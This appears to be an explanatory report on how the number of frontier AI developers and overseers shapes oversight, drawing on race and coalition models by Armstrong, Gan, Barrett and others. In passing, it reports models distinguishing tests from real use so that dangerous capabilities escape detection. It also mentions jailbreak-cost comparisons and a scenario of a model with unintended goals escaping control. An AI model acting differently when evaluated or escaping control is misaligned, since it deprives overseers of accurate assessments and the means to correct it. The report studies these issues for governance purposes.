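# How the number of frontier AI developers and overseers affects the strength of oversight

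## What is being counted, and what strong oversight means

Frontier developers are the few companies that build the world's most capable general-purpose AI models, known as frontier AI. They test their own models for dangers such as help with cyberattacks or biological weapons. Many also publish a safety framework, a policy that lists the capabilities they consider dangerous and the safeguards each one triggers. Oversight begins when an overseer outside the company checks that work. The overseer may be a government agency or a private firm that the developer pays.

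The number of developers and the number of overseers affect oversight in different ways. Adding a developer changes how much the others could gain by hurrying, while adding an overseer changes the odds that somebody notices a problem and may also give developers another place to seek approval. People who complain that AI has "too many players" to be safe usually don't distinguish between the two.

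### Three numbers

The complaint could refer to the developers in the market, the developers that a regime binds, or the overseers who check them. Here, a regime means a set of safety rules or commitments and the bodies that check compliance.

In late November 2026, Anthropic led the market. Its Claude Fable 5.2 scored 65 points on an index by the testing firm Artificial Analysis, according to Tom's Hardware's *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat*. OpenAI, Google and Meta were also ahead of the best Chinese model, Moonshot AI's Kimi K3.1 Pro, which scored 47. Lists of frontier developers usually also include xAI, which belongs to SpaceX; Alibaba, ByteDance, DeepSeek and Z.ai in China; and Mistral in France.

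The number of frontier developers depends on where one draws the line. In July, the newsletter Big Technology's *AI Model Prices Are Falling At The Worst Moment* predicted six or more instead of two or three. Two months later, in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*, the commentator Alberto saw two companies dominating, Anthropic and OpenAI. The *AI Safety Index* (2026), for which the nonprofit Future of Life Institute has experts grade companies on safety, covered nine. *Quién es quién en la carrera por el dominio* (2026), a guide in the Spanish newspaper El Periódico, listed 13, of which six were American, six Chinese and one European.

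The number of frontier developers also changes within months. In March, Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) ranked Anthropic, xAI, Google and OpenAI almost level by human votes, with Alibaba and DeepSeek not far below. In August, the Los Angeles Times' *China's AI blitz puts OpenAI and Anthropic in a 'death zone'* (2026) described a new Alibaba model as apparently equal to Anthropic's best. By November, Tom's Hardware reported that Chinese models lagged by up to nine months, and blamed tighter American controls on chips and on copying from Western models. Artificial Analysis had changed its scoring in the meantime, which may explain some of the drop. Either way, a regime that lists its members by name can go out of date within a year.

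Any one regime covers fewer developers. The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a voluntary pledge of September 2026, has six signatories, including the chip maker Nvidia (Infosecurity Magazine, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, also had six members, according to a 2025 version of its *Membership* page. Only Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI appear on both lists, and neither list includes a Chinese company. Softer commitments cover more companies. In the *International AI Safety Report*, Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) counted 12 companies that published or updated a safety framework in 2025.

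The number of developers a law binds depends on what triggers the law, so it can change even when the market does not. Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025), in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, discuss SB 1047, a California bill vetoed in 2024, which would have applied to models whose training took more than 10^26 computing operations. In the month of the veto, OpenAI released o1-mini, a small model that beat many frontier models at coding and mathematics and almost certainly fell below that threshold. Ball and Ramakrishnan would rather base the trigger on a property of the company, such as its yearly spending on AI research. They also point out that developers have a reason to keep models just under a threshold, and that two states might measure computing differently and so disagree about whether the same model counts.

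In late 2026, the overseers are public authorities, private verifiers and self-appointed graders. Some public authorities mainly test models. The UK's AI Security Institute, for instance, measured how far freely downloadable models trail closed ones, in a study covered by NDTV's *Chinese AI Is Catching Up To The US Faster Than Before*. Others can give orders, as the US Commerce Department did in June when it had Anthropic suspend a new model. California, New York and Illinois have also passed safety laws. Verifiers such as METR and Apollo Research audit or evaluate developers, usually under contract, and need the developer to grant them access. Apollo Research (2026) reports that several companies have voluntarily allowed testing before release. Amodei (2026), Anthropic's chief executive, wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that the company now has embedded evaluators, and OpenAI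 has promised evaluators the same "employee-like access", according to International Business Times Australia's *OpenAI vs Anthropic vs Gemini vs Grok*. Graders such as the Future of Life Institute don't need permission, but they work mostly from what companies choose to make public.

### The four parts of strength

Strength of oversight has four parts. Coverage is how many developers the rules apply to, and strictness is how much the rules require of them. Detection is how often overseers find a breach, and consequence is what happens when they find one.

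An oversight regime can be strong in one part and weak in another. The Commerce Department's order against Anthropic's Fable 5 came within days of the release and was about as heavy a consequence as a company can face. But the Future of Life Institute notes that the department issued it as an export-control directive on national security grounds. No safety rule had specified beforehand what Anthropic was allowed to do.

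Detection seems to be the part of oversight under the most strain. *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) describes how outside evaluators often get limited access to the model, limited information and little time. The European Union's code of practice for AI developers calls for "appropriate" access but does not define the word. Bengio and colleagues report that it has become more common for models to distinguish tests from real use, so a dangerous capability may go undetected until after release.

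Poor detection weakens the rest. It limits strictness, because negotiators hesitate to ban what nobody can detect. An opinion column in The New Indian Express, *Who gets to set AI's speed?*, gives the example of the 1963 nuclear test ban treaty, which outlawed tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water but not underground, because other countries could not detect underground tests from a distance. Poor detection also weakens consequence. If a developer would gain $10 million by skipping a test and has a one-in-ten risk of being caught, it comes out ahead on average when the fine is below $100 million.

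There is often a tradeoff between coverage and strictness. Suppose four developers agree to hold back every new model for 90 days while outside testers examine it. A fifth will join only if the wait is 30 days, and the four accept. Coverage rises from four developers to five, but strictness falls by two thirds, and detection probably falls too, since the testers now have one month to do what used to take three. If the fifth developer is far behind the others, the regime is almost certainly no stronger, because the members have given up 60 days of testing on the most dangerous models to gain 30 on the least dangerous. If the fifth is close behind, the 90-day wait might not have lasted anyway.

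Rivals outside an oversight regime can still limit how strict it is. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (September 2026), Amodei argued for slowing AI development but accepted that companies in democracies can slow down only by as much as they lead their Chinese rivals. In *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing*, Qian asked people in Washington how large a lead would be enough, and nobody had a clear answer.

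### Why developers might do less than they should

In economics, an externality is a harm that falls on someone other than the person who causes it. The hazard externality is the part of the danger from one developer's speed that others bear. In *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, Gan (2026) models an industry in which a catastrophe at any one developer wipes out every developer's stake. With three equal developers, each weighs only a third of the loss its haste may cause the industry, and with six, only a sixth. Gan leaves out harm to the public, so the real gap between the loss a developer weighs and the total loss should be wider.

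Free riding is the same problem viewed in terms of benefits. A developer that waits, or spends heavily on safety, bears the full expense, while its rivals get part of the safety without contributing. This is why so much of the debate concerns rules that bind every developer at once rather than one company's pledge. Amodei separates proposals on this basis. He says a single company can admit embedded evaluators on its own, while limits on the rate of progress need the whole industry. The Future of Life Institute found that Anthropic, OpenAI and the head of Google DeepMind all supported the option of a pause in 2026, provided that well-funded companies in several countries stopped together under verifiable terms. None offered to pause first. Fear of free riders would explain this, but so would a simple preference for carrying on.

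A race to the bottom also requires developers to react to each other, with each lowering its safety effort because its rivals have lowered theirs. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence (2026)*, a survey of 272 experts, describes the result as a higher risk that competing developers release "unsafe and error-prone systems". There is some sign of such a race. The Future of Life Institute reported in July that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or dropped pledges to pause on their own if a model came near a danger line. Some of them tied the change to what competitors do. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) concluded that the voluntary system had begun to erode before governments had a durable replacement. These changes are consistent with a race, but they don't prove that rivalry was the cause, because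 all four companies were also finding out how burdensome their earlier promises would be.

When there are several overseers, a developer can choose the one most likely to approve it, which is called verifier shopping. Even if every verifier is honest, the one that asks for the least evidence gets the work, and the others learn that strictness loses them business. The White House accord leaves room for this because it doesn't say who will pick the outside auditors or what standard they will apply, as NDTV Profit's *'Robust Internal Control'* (2026) pointed out. As a sensible first step, the Future of Life Institute has begun to ask companies about their financial ties to the evaluators they use.

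### The case for few and the case for many

The case for having few developers rests on the pressures above and on the workload of testing. Google, OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta released 12 models between 7 October and 18 November 2026, and 44 in the year to 18 November, according to *एआई की रेस हुई तेज* (2026) in the Hindi daily Amar Ujala. A team that spent two weeks testing each model would need 88 weeks to test the 44 from these four companies alone.

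However, having several developers lets an overseer compare them. The safety organisation FAR.AI tested four leading models under identical conditions to estimate how much an attacker would have to spend to make each one reliably help with a chemical, biological or cyber attack. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard (2026)* reports that two of them, Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, had no general weakness that cost less than an estimated $14,000 to find. Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro could each be broken for under $300. If there were only one developer, nobody could have known whether $300 was a poor result. FAR.AI then drew up a minimum standard based entirely on the defences of peer developers, so a developer that falls short can hardly claim that the standard is impossible to meet.

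Amodei thinks rivalry can raise standards directly, in what he calls a race to the top. Anthropic asks new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which safety practice won them over, and he says those companies soon take an interest in it. The evidence is his own account as Anthropic's chief executive. The blogger thezvi, in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, likes the mechanism but objects that a leading company causes its rivals to move faster as well as to adopt better habits.

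Two or three developers are easier to bring into negotiations than many, which may make a rule easier to agree on. But they may also benefit from negotiating, and their power may make the rule harder for the public to trust. When the heads of the big developers informally agreed in September 2026 to slow down, critics called the agreement a cartel. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, asks why the firms running the race, and especially the one winning it, should get to police it.

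The case for having several overseers is that different people notice different things, and that five bodies are harder for a company to charm or keep uninformed than one. The case against is that each body may assume another has looked, which leaves gaps, and that the developer can choose among them. METR's assessment of Anthropic in November 2026 illustrates both arguments. According to a summary by Globaia, Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying it could speed up other developers, and METR conceded that the public has to rely on METR's judgment more than would be ideal. A second verifier with the same access could have confirmed or disputed that judgment, but two verifiers with half the access each might have had too little information to reach one.

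## Economic models of how more developers change speed and safety

The case for having few developers rests on the assumption that each new rival makes the others hurry. Economists have examined this assumption using models of a simplified industry in which each firm has something to win and something to lose. They look for a Nash equilibrium, a set of choices in which no firm could do better by changing only its own. These models are based on assumptions rather than data from real developers, so their numbers are not forecasts. They are useful mainly for identifying the conditions under which an extra developer makes things worse.

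### An early race model

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models n teams racing to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a random capability between zero and a maximum, μ. Each team then picks a safety level s, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (total safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is its capability minus its safety level, and the team with the highest score builds the first AI. The winner's AI works with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s.

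How much a team minds losing depends on e, the enmity between teams. A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's success at 1 − e, so it doesn't care who wins when e is 0 and regards a rival's success as no better than a disaster when e is 1.

In the simplest case, no team knows any team's capability, including its own. Suppose a team lowers its safety level by a small amount ε. Its chance of winning rises by ε/μ, and winning instead of losing is worth s × e to the team. But the team already had a 1/n chance of winning, and in that case it now faces an extra ε risk of disaster. The gain and the loss balance when s = μ/(en). If μ and e are both 1, two teams each choose a safety level of 1/2, which gives a 50% chance of disaster, while five teams each choose 1/5, which gives an 80% chance.

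In this model, more rivals make a team more reckless because it has less to lose. The danger added by cutting corners can spoil a victory the team would have had anyway. Without cutting corners, a team would win half the time in a race of two but only a fifth of the time in a race of five.

Even in this model, adding teams can lower the risk of disaster if each team knows its own capability but not its rivals'. A strong team then expects to win and is careful, while a weak one takes more risks. With enmity at one half and μ at 1, so that recklessness matters a lot, going from two teams to five raises the chance of disaster from 56% to 72%. With μ at 5, so that skill matters far more, the same increase in teams lowers the chance from 3.0% to 1.3%, because the best of five teams is rarely a weak one.

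Armstrong and colleagues also found that the race becomes more dangerous when teams know more about capabilities. With two teams, full enmity and μ at 4, disaster never happens if no team knows any capability, including its own. It happens 8% of the time if each team knows only its own capability, and 23% of the time if every team knows everyone's, because a leader that sees a rival close behind cuts its precautions to stay ahead. This matters for oversight because an overseer that publishes capability tests also tells every developer how close the race is.

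In a preliminary draft, *Information Hazards in Races for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, Emery, Park and Trager (2022) traced that result to the rule that the highest score always wins, however small the margin. If luck also plays a part, public knowledge often makes the race safer, because developers that learn they are far apart compete less. They also dropped the assumption that only the winner can cause a disaster. In their two-player version, the danger rises as the loser's precautions matter more, because losers tend to be weaker and take fewer precautions, and each player relies on the other's caution. This weakens the case for a regime that covers only the leaders.

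### Dividing a fixed pool of resources

Unlike the 2013 model, which has no budgets, *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) gives each firm limited resources to divide between speed and safety. The firms compete to be first to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches or beats people at a wide range of mental work. Speed raises a firm's chance of winning, while safety lowers the chance of an existential catastrophe but delays AGI.

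When the industry's total resources are held fixed and divided among more firms, each firm in the model puts a larger share into speed, so the industry moves faster and AGI is more likely to be catastrophic when it comes. As an invented example, two firms with 50 units of computing power each might devote 20 to safety, for a total of 40. Five firms with 20 units each might devote only 4, for a total of 20, which is half as much safety spending from the same 100 units.

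There is also a critical number of firms above which a firm expects to lose, rather than gain, from achieving AGI but races anyway. Dziuda explained in a UChicago Harris article (2026) that a catastrophe hurts a firm whether or not it is in the market, so the firm may as well take part and hope to win.

Suppose a firm gains 10 if it wins and nothing goes wrong, and loses 10 in a catastrophe, whoever causes it. If the chance of catastrophe is 60%, even a firm certain of winning expects to lose 2. But a firm that stays out while others race expects to lose 6, and one that joins with a one-in-four chance of winning expects to lose only 5. This example ignores the danger that the firm adds by joining. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) calls this situation the "suicide region". In its model, the prospect of a shared disaster does not make players hold back, however large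 the disaster is. Verifying research slows the race during development but makes its final stage less stable.

The critical number also determines whether extra resources make AGI safer. More resources per firm always bring AGI sooner, according to Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues. When there are few firms, extra resources can also make AGI less likely to be catastrophic, because firms can then invest in safety as well as speed. Presumably a firm that expects to gain from AGI also has more reason to protect that gain. When there are many firms, extra resources can make catastrophe more likely. A cap on computing power could therefore increase the risk in an industry with few firms and reduce it in one with many, and it isn't clear which describes today's industry.

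### What a month's delay has to save

Gan tries to estimate the size of the effect. His model covers what he calls the takeoff period, which starts when AI can automate the work of machine-learning engineers and ends when AI surpasses human scientists in every field. Each developer's computing power doubles every six months. The developer uses 5% of it for safety research, chooses how much to use for making models more capable, and uses the rest to serve customers.

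Safety research builds up knowledge that makes every later model less dangerous. Slower development gives that knowledge more time to accumulate before models become powerful, but it also prolongs exposure to models that are already risky. With Gan's numbers, the benefit of the extra knowledge outweighs the harm of the longer exposure, so delay lowers the risk.

He measures danger as a hazard, the monthly rate at which a catastrophe would occur, and adds it up over the takeoff period. The value of a month is the amount by which one more month of delay lowers that total. A developer accepts the delay only if the value of a month is at least

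Nr + κ(N−1)π

Here N is the number of developers, and r is the discount rate, or how much less money is worth when it arrives a month later. Gan sets r at 0.25%. The winner of the race takes a commercial prize, and π is that prize's share of everything the developers stand to have at the end. The term κ measures how much a head start improves a developer's odds of winning. At Gan's value of 7.5% a month, a one-year lead multiplies a developer's odds against any one rival by 2.5.

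In an example of the formula with three developers, where π is one half, a developer that arrives a month later loses 0.25% from waiting and another 2.5% from worse odds of winning the prize, for a total of 2.75%. In return, it lowers the hazard by only a third as much as all three would by slowing together. A third of the value of a month must therefore be at least 2.75%, which makes the hurdle about 8.3%.

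To vary the number of developers, Gan keeps the prize at three times the stake that each developer retains whether it wins or not. That makes π equal to 3/(3+N), and the hurdles are:

- Two developers: 2 × 0.25 + 7.5 × 1 × 3/5 = 5.0% a month
- Three developers: 3 × 0.25 + 7.5 × 2 × 1/2 = 8.3% a month
- Four developers: 4 × 0.25 + 7.5 × 3 × 3/7 = 10.6% a month

Under a common rule that sets the same research share for every developer, waiting doesn't change any developer's position relative to the others, and the industry takes the whole hazard into account. The hurdle then falls to the discount rate alone.

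| Developers | Hurdle (% a month) | Computing power spent on capability research | Takeoff period | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two, racing | 5.0 | 11% | 27.7 months | 53% |
| Three, racing | 8.3 | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
| Four, racing | 10.6 | 95% | 14.6 months | 81% |
| Any number, common rule | 0.25 | 0.06% | 69 months | 6% |

In this version of the model, going from three developers to two lowers the chance of catastrophe by 22 percentage points, while keeping all three and binding them to a common rule lowers it by 69 points. The number of developers matters only when there is no common rule. An overseer would also have about twice as long to work if two developers were racing instead of four.

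These inputs are a scenario, not estimates. The 75% chance of catastrophe, the 18 months and the three companies come from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. Gan then chose κ so that three racing developers would spend exactly 50% of their computing power on capability research. The row for three developers therefore mostly repeats his inputs, and only the other rows are results.

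The common rule is also very severe. A research share of 0.06% is close to a halt at first, and the industry finishes only because its computing power grows nearly 3,000-fold over the 69 months. If the rule may delay arrival by no more than a year, the best result is a takeoff period of 30 months and a 47% chance of catastrophe, which is only slightly better than racing with two developers.

Gan also reruns the model with a 25% chance of catastrophe at full speed. The hurdle for three racing developers drops from 8.3% to 1.7% a month, and a common rule lowers the chance of catastrophe from 25% to about 4%. The direction of the result is the same, but the gap is less than a third as wide. If the chance of catastrophe at full speed is below roughly 12%, the model can't reproduce the assumed race, because developers would want to go faster than 50% even with no prize for arriving early. Surveys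 of AI researchers give median risks of 5 to 10%. Gan's figure should be higher because it assumes a full-speed takeoff, but nobody knows by how much.

### Restraint, safety effort and publication

One developer's restraint achieves much less than a common rule. Gan finds that if one of the three developers cuts its research share to 0.06%, the other two reduce theirs only from 50% to 35%, and the chance of catastrophe falls from 75% to 57%. The cautious developer gives up almost all its capability research, but the risk falls by only about a quarter as much as it would if the same limit bound all three. With a milder limit of 10%, the risk falls to 68% if one developer adopts it, compared with 52% if all three do.

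According to UChicago Harris's account of work by Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues, if one firm can convincingly commit to caution, its competitors should slow down too, and everyone may end up better off. In Gan's model, whether competitors follow depends partly on the number of developers, N. When one developer slows slightly, the others also slow only if the prize is more than N(N−2) times the stake that each developer keeps anyway. If the prize is smaller, they speed up. The threshold is zero with two developers, so the rival always slows, but it rises to 3 with three developers, 8 with four and 15 with five. A developer that slows first is therefore much more likely to be followed in an industry of two than in an industry of five.

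According to Gan, a voluntary pledge by all three wouldn't hold either, because each would gain by speeding up again. In his model, each developer chooses one speed and keeps it, so none can promise to wait on the condition that the others do too. Fudenberg and Koh (2026) let two firms adjust as they go in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, and find conditions under which both pause without government intervention.

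Most oversight covers safety work but not speed. In Gan's model, requiring every developer to raise the share of its computing power devoted to safety from 5% to 25% lowers the chance of catastrophe from 75% to 54%, about as much as removing one of the three developers would. But the developers also race harder, putting all their remaining computing power into capability research, because their safety knowledge leaves less hazard for a delay to remove and so they gain less by waiting. With the same 25% safety share and a common rule on speed, the risk would be 4%.

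In Gan's model, better safety research also leads developers to speed up. If each month of safety research produced 25% more knowledge, the chance of catastrophe would fall from 75% to 63% at an unchanged speed. But developers respond by raising their research share to 61%, so the risk falls only to 66%, which erases about a quarter of the improvement. Gan therefore expects the White House accord, which audits safety without limiting speed, to lower risk but not to slow the race.

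In the model, developers would also slow to the common-rule pace without a speed limit if they all published their capability findings immediately. They would all work from the same knowledge, so none could get ahead and there would be no race. Each developer's research would also bring forward everyone's arrival and raise the danger from everyone's models in equal proportion. Each developer would therefore weigh the whole hazard against the downside of waiting, as the industry would under a common rule, and research would fall to the same 0.06%.

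This is compatible with the finding of Armstrong and colleagues that information is dangerous, because teams in their model learn how good their rivals are without getting any better themselves. In Gan's case, teams receive the capability itself, so there is no longer a lead to defend.

Publication would be much more complicated in practice. Even a few months' delay would give the publishing developer a head start, and any research it kept private would revive the race. Gan also leaves out the possibility that foreign rivals could read the findings. The catastrophe he considers is a model with unintended goals escaping control, so his calculation excludes the harm people might do with published findings. His result is best read as an explanation of why developers race, not as advice to publish everything.

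### When another developer does less harm

Gan's main result depends on how an extra developer changes the danger. The main version assumes that three developers at a given speed create the same total hazard as two, so each is responsible for a smaller share of it. As the number of developers grows from two to four, the hurdle rises from 5.0% to 10.6%, mostly because each developer counts a half, then a third, then a quarter of the hazard. The value of a month of speed to each developer barely changes, from 2.5% with two developers to 2.75% with three and about 2.7% with four.

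Gan also tries the opposite assumption, that each developer's line of research carries a fixed hazard. The hurdle is then 7.5% with two developers, 8.3% with three, 8.0% with four and 7.5% with five. Beyond three, an extra rival makes the others slightly more careful but adds another source of danger. For a fourth developer to leave the total risk unchanged, all four would have to cut their own hazard by a quarter, and the drop in the hurdle is far too small to achieve that. Total risk still rises in all of Gan's cases from one developer to five.

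The conclusion that having more developers is worse therefore still holds, but for a different reason. A common rule can make the number of developers irrelevant if the danger is divided among them. But if each developer adds its own danger, the number matters even when nobody is racing, and an overseer has to watch every developer.

The value of a head start can matter as much as the number of developers. When Gan makes the contest half as sensitive to arrival dates, three developers produce a 49% chance of catastrophe, slightly less than two developers do under his usual assumptions. Arriving first would be worth less if customers could easily switch to a later, better model. A regulator might therefore improve safety as much by making switching easier as by removing a competitor, and with far less controversy.

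#### Customers and liability

In Gan's model, developers also earn nothing extra by selling a safer product. *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (Tsoy, 2026) studies a market in which firms do profit from safety. One provider sells access to its model to several competing firms, such as travel agencies that run customer-service chatbots. If a chatbot gives a customer bad legal advice about cancelling a booking, the agency is fined or its reputation suffers. An agency with fewer such accidents has lower costs and takes business from the others. Competition therefore generally leads the agencies to spend more on safety than would maximise the industry's profits.

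As more agencies compete, each earns less profit and so spends less on safety. But the provider can sell the same improvement to all of them, so it spends more as their number grows. Total safety investment falls at first as agencies join, then rises again once the provider makes most of the investment. Even so, the provider may spend too little, because it has to bargain over its fees and receives only part of the benefit it creates.

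This is weaker support for having many frontier developers than it first appears. Tsoy's main model has only one developer, and the number of firms that buy from it increases. He also excludes catastrophic risks and considers lesser errors that training on more data can reduce. A customer such as a travel agency finds out quickly when its chatbot misleads people, but it would have no such experience to help it judge a danger that has never occurred.

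Liability might fill some of that gap. In Tsoy's model, higher fines for accidents raise safety investment, but they also reduce profits and may slow AI adoption. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* extends the argument to existential risk, where well-designed private liability can deter unsafe deployment.

Gan's model gives a rough estimate of the possible gain. If each of three developers had to take into account all the hazard from its own research, while still competing for the prize, the research share would fall from 50% to about 3% and the chance of catastrophe from 75% to 33%. That is nearly twice the benefit of removing a developer. But a catastrophe in his model would leave no developer to sue, so liability would have to cost developers something before the disaster, for example through compulsory insurance.

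#### Waiting for a rival to go first

Competition can also make a developer wait. *AI Safety and Competition* (Choi, Jeon and Menicucci, 2026) compares a market with one firm to a market with two, over two periods. A firm can launch its AI in the first period, when it may turn out to be unsafe, or test it privately and decide in the second whether to launch. A launch shows everyone whether the technology is safe, and the firm withdraws it if it isn't. If only one firm launches early and its technology is safe, it keeps more than half the market when the other follows. The two technologies may also share flaws, because AI developers build on similar methods, so one firm's launch can give the other evidence about the safety of its own technology.

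Suppose two firms are each developing an AI that has a 55% chance of being unsafe. A safe launch earns 1 and an unsafe launch loses 1, so launching early loses 0.10 on average. Private tests catch every flaw, so the firms would do better jointly by waiting. A firm that launches early keeps 80% of the market instead of 50%, but this advantage matters only if both technologies are safe.

If the flaws are independent, both technologies are safe about 20% of the time, and the head start is worth 0.06, which isn't enough to justify launching alone. But if the rival is launching anyway, the two firms split the market and the expected loss, which comes to 0.05 each, and launching early becomes worthwhile. Fear of missing out can start a race that both firms would rather avoid.

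If the flaws are strongly correlated (0.8 on a scale from 0 to 1), both technologies are safe about 40% of the time. The head start is then worth 0.12, and each firm launches early whatever the other does. So two developers with similar technology can be more dangerous than two with different technology.

Shared flaws have the opposite effect when private tests are less reliable. If both firms' technologies have the same flaws, each firm can best test its own AI by watching the other launch. Suppose the chance of a flaw is 60%, private tests catch 80% of flaws, and an early launcher keeps 60% of the market. A firm that launches alone expects to earn 0.04, while the rival that watches expects 0.16. Neither launches, so each expects 0.09, although each would expect 0.10 if they launched together.

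Choi and colleagues call this insufficient entry because it leaves the firms' joint profit lower than it could be. But they find that when a catastrophe would greatly harm the public, society does best if nobody launches early, unless the future counts for much more than the present. In that case, a developer that waits to watch its rival may benefit society.

Whether competition makes firms hurry or wait depends on how likely the technology is to be unsafe. For a given head-start advantage, firms tend to race to the bottom when that likelihood is lower. As it rises, they begin to wait for each other, and eventually nobody launches early, with or without competition. If developers privately think their models are fairly safe, competition is more likely to hurry them than to hold them back.

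Choi and colleagues find that even a monopolist is too willing to launch if it bears too little of the harm. When a safe launch benefits consumers as much as it benefits the firm, the firm should be liable for half the total harm, because with less liability it takes risks that society would reject. With two firms, the right level of liability corrects the choice they would make jointly, but each may still race for a head start. Since a regulator may have few ways to shrink that head start, Choi and colleagues see a case for direct rules based on risk assessment, such as those in the EU's AI Act.

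## Models of how many developers a safety agreement can hold

Direct rules need an enforcer. Without one, developers will keep a safety agreement only while it suits each of them. In January 2026, Demis Hassabis, who heads Google DeepMind, said he would probably support a pause if he knew every competitor would pause too. Amodei agreed, but added that such a deal would be very hard to enforce (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026, *Racing to Ruin*).

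Treaties between countries have the same weakness, because no court can force a government to comply. Economists have therefore studied which treaties could hold without enforcement. They look for a stable coalition, a group that no member gains by leaving and no outsider gains by joining.

### A game with five developers

Suppose there are five identical developers. A developer that does safety work gives up 1 unit of value, and every developer, including that one, gains g units. If g is 0.4, no developer will do the work alone, because it would give up 1 unit and get back 0.4. But each developer's work is worth 2 units to the five of them together, so they would all be better off if everyone did it.

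| Developers doing the safety work | Gain to each of them | Gain to each of the others | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −0.6 | 0.4 | 1 |
| 2 | −0.2 | 0.8 | 2 |
| 3 | 0.2 | 1.2 | 3 |
| 4 | 0.6 | 1.6 | 4 |
| 5 | 1.0 | – | 5 |

Members of an agreement decide together whether to do the work. If k members do it, each gains kg − 1, so the work is worthwhile only if k is at least 1/g. Here 1/g is 2.5, so the agreement needs at least three members for the work to go ahead.

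An agreement of three is stable. If one member left, the other two would stop their safety work, and the leaver's gain would fall from 0.2 to nothing. If a fourth developer joined, it would give up 1 for an extra 0.4 of safety, and its gain would fall from 1.2 to 0.6. Larger agreements are unstable for the same reason. A developer that leaves a group of five saves 1 and loses only 0.4, because the other four keep working. The stable size is therefore the smallest whole number at or above 1/g, however many developers exist.

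So three developers join and gain 0.2 each, while two stay out and gain 1.2 each. The total gain is 3, compared with 5 if all had joined. Every developer would rather be one of the two that stay out, and the game doesn't determine which three join. It's also possible that nobody joins, since one developer joining alone would change nothing.

The number of developers determines how much of the industry the agreement covers. Three developers join whether the industry has three or ten, and with ten the total is 9 out of a possible 30. This assumes that g, the value of one developer's safety work to each of the others, stays at 0.4 however many developers there are. If they share a fixed amount of danger, as in the main version of Gan's model, g falls as the number of developers rises. With ten developers and a g of 0.2, five would join, for a total of 5 out of a possible 10.

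The agreement can shrink when safety work becomes more valuable. If g rises to 0.6, two developers are enough to make the work worthwhile, so the other three can leave it to them. The total is then 4 out of a possible 10.

### Strict agreements and broad ones

In this game, developers either do the safety work or don't. *Self-Enforcing International Environmental Agreements* (Barrett, 1994) studies treaties whose members also choose how much to do. The FAO, the UN's food and agriculture agency, works through Barrett's model with ten countries that share a pollution problem. Each further cut in pollution costs a country more than the last.

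Without a treaty, each country cuts 40 units. If three join, each member cuts 120 and earns 4,600, while the seven outsiders still cut 40 each and earn 6,200. An outsider that became the fourth member would earn 5,600, which is less than it earns by staying out, so no other country joins. With these costs, the stable size is three whenever there are at least three countries.

With three of the ten countries as members, the treaty raises the total payoff from 38,000 to 57,200. Full cooperation would raise it to 200,000, so the treaty achieves 12% of the possible gain. By the same formulas, a three-member treaty would achieve 45% of the possible gain if there were five countries, and all of it if there were three.

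Other assumptions about costs and benefits give stable agreements of any size, from no members to everyone. But according to the FAO, large groups sign only when cooperation would gain them very little. When one country leaves a large treaty, the others each lose so little that they have no reason to respond harshly. Barrett also modelled countries that deal with each other repeatedly and can renegotiate, and again found that treaties could do little.

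Negotiators can try to attract more members by weakening the terms. *International Cooperation and the International Commons* (Barrett, 1999) describes this as a choice between "narrow but deep" and "broad but shallow" treaties. Barrett favours the broad kind when spreading the cuts among more countries lowers the total cost. In the five-country example, three strict members and two outsiders together cut 440 units of pollution at a cost of 5,800. Five countries cutting 88 units each would achieve the same total for 4,840, because each country's first cuts are the cheapest.

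A treaty with weaker terms can also be enforced with smaller threats. To stop one of these five countries from leaving, the other four need only threaten to reduce their own cuts from 88 units to 80. Under the best possible treaty, each country would cut 200 units, and the other four would have to threaten to drop to 120 or below. Barrett argues that countries often won't carry out such large threats, because doing so would hurt them too.

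In the developer game, however, weaker terms don't attract more members. Halving the safety work halves both its burden and its benefit, so it still takes three members to make the work worthwhile. A broad, weak agreement makes sense only if the first steps add a lot of safety relative to their burden. Basic testing before release may meet that condition, but a long delay is much less likely to.

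A broad agreement can also look more successful than it is. Downs, Rocke and Barsoom (1996), in *Is the good news about compliance good news about cooperation?*, accepted that countries mostly comply with treaties even when there is little enforcement, but disputed the conclusion that enforcement hardly matters. They thought the important thing was a treaty's depth, or how far it makes countries depart from what they would have done without it. High compliance may only show that the treaty required very little.

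If the five developers all promised only the safety work they had already planned, the agreement would have full membership and perfect compliance but achieve nothing. Compliance figures for an AI accord are therefore hard to interpret without some idea of what the signatories would have done anyway.

Barrett thinks that keeping members in a treaty is harder than making them comply. The worst breach to worry about is a member behaving as it would outside the treaty, so if the others can deter it from leaving, they can deter that breach too. But they have to be able to see the breach, and AI developers can do a lot of work before outsiders know about it.

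### Two developers that can respond to each other

In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh model two firms that can speed up, slow down or pause at any time. Safety knowledge advances at a fixed speed, slower than the firms' top speed. A disaster that would end both firms' profits is possible only when the more capable firm has advanced beyond what safety knowledge can handle.

Fudenberg and Koh describe how two equally capable firms could restrain themselves. Both race while they are below the safety limit, and at the limit they advance only as fast as safety knowledge does. If they are slightly past it, both pause until safety catches up. If they are far past it, both race, because during a long pause they would give up too much growth and still be in danger for most of the wait. Restraint may therefore be impossible if the firms start too late.

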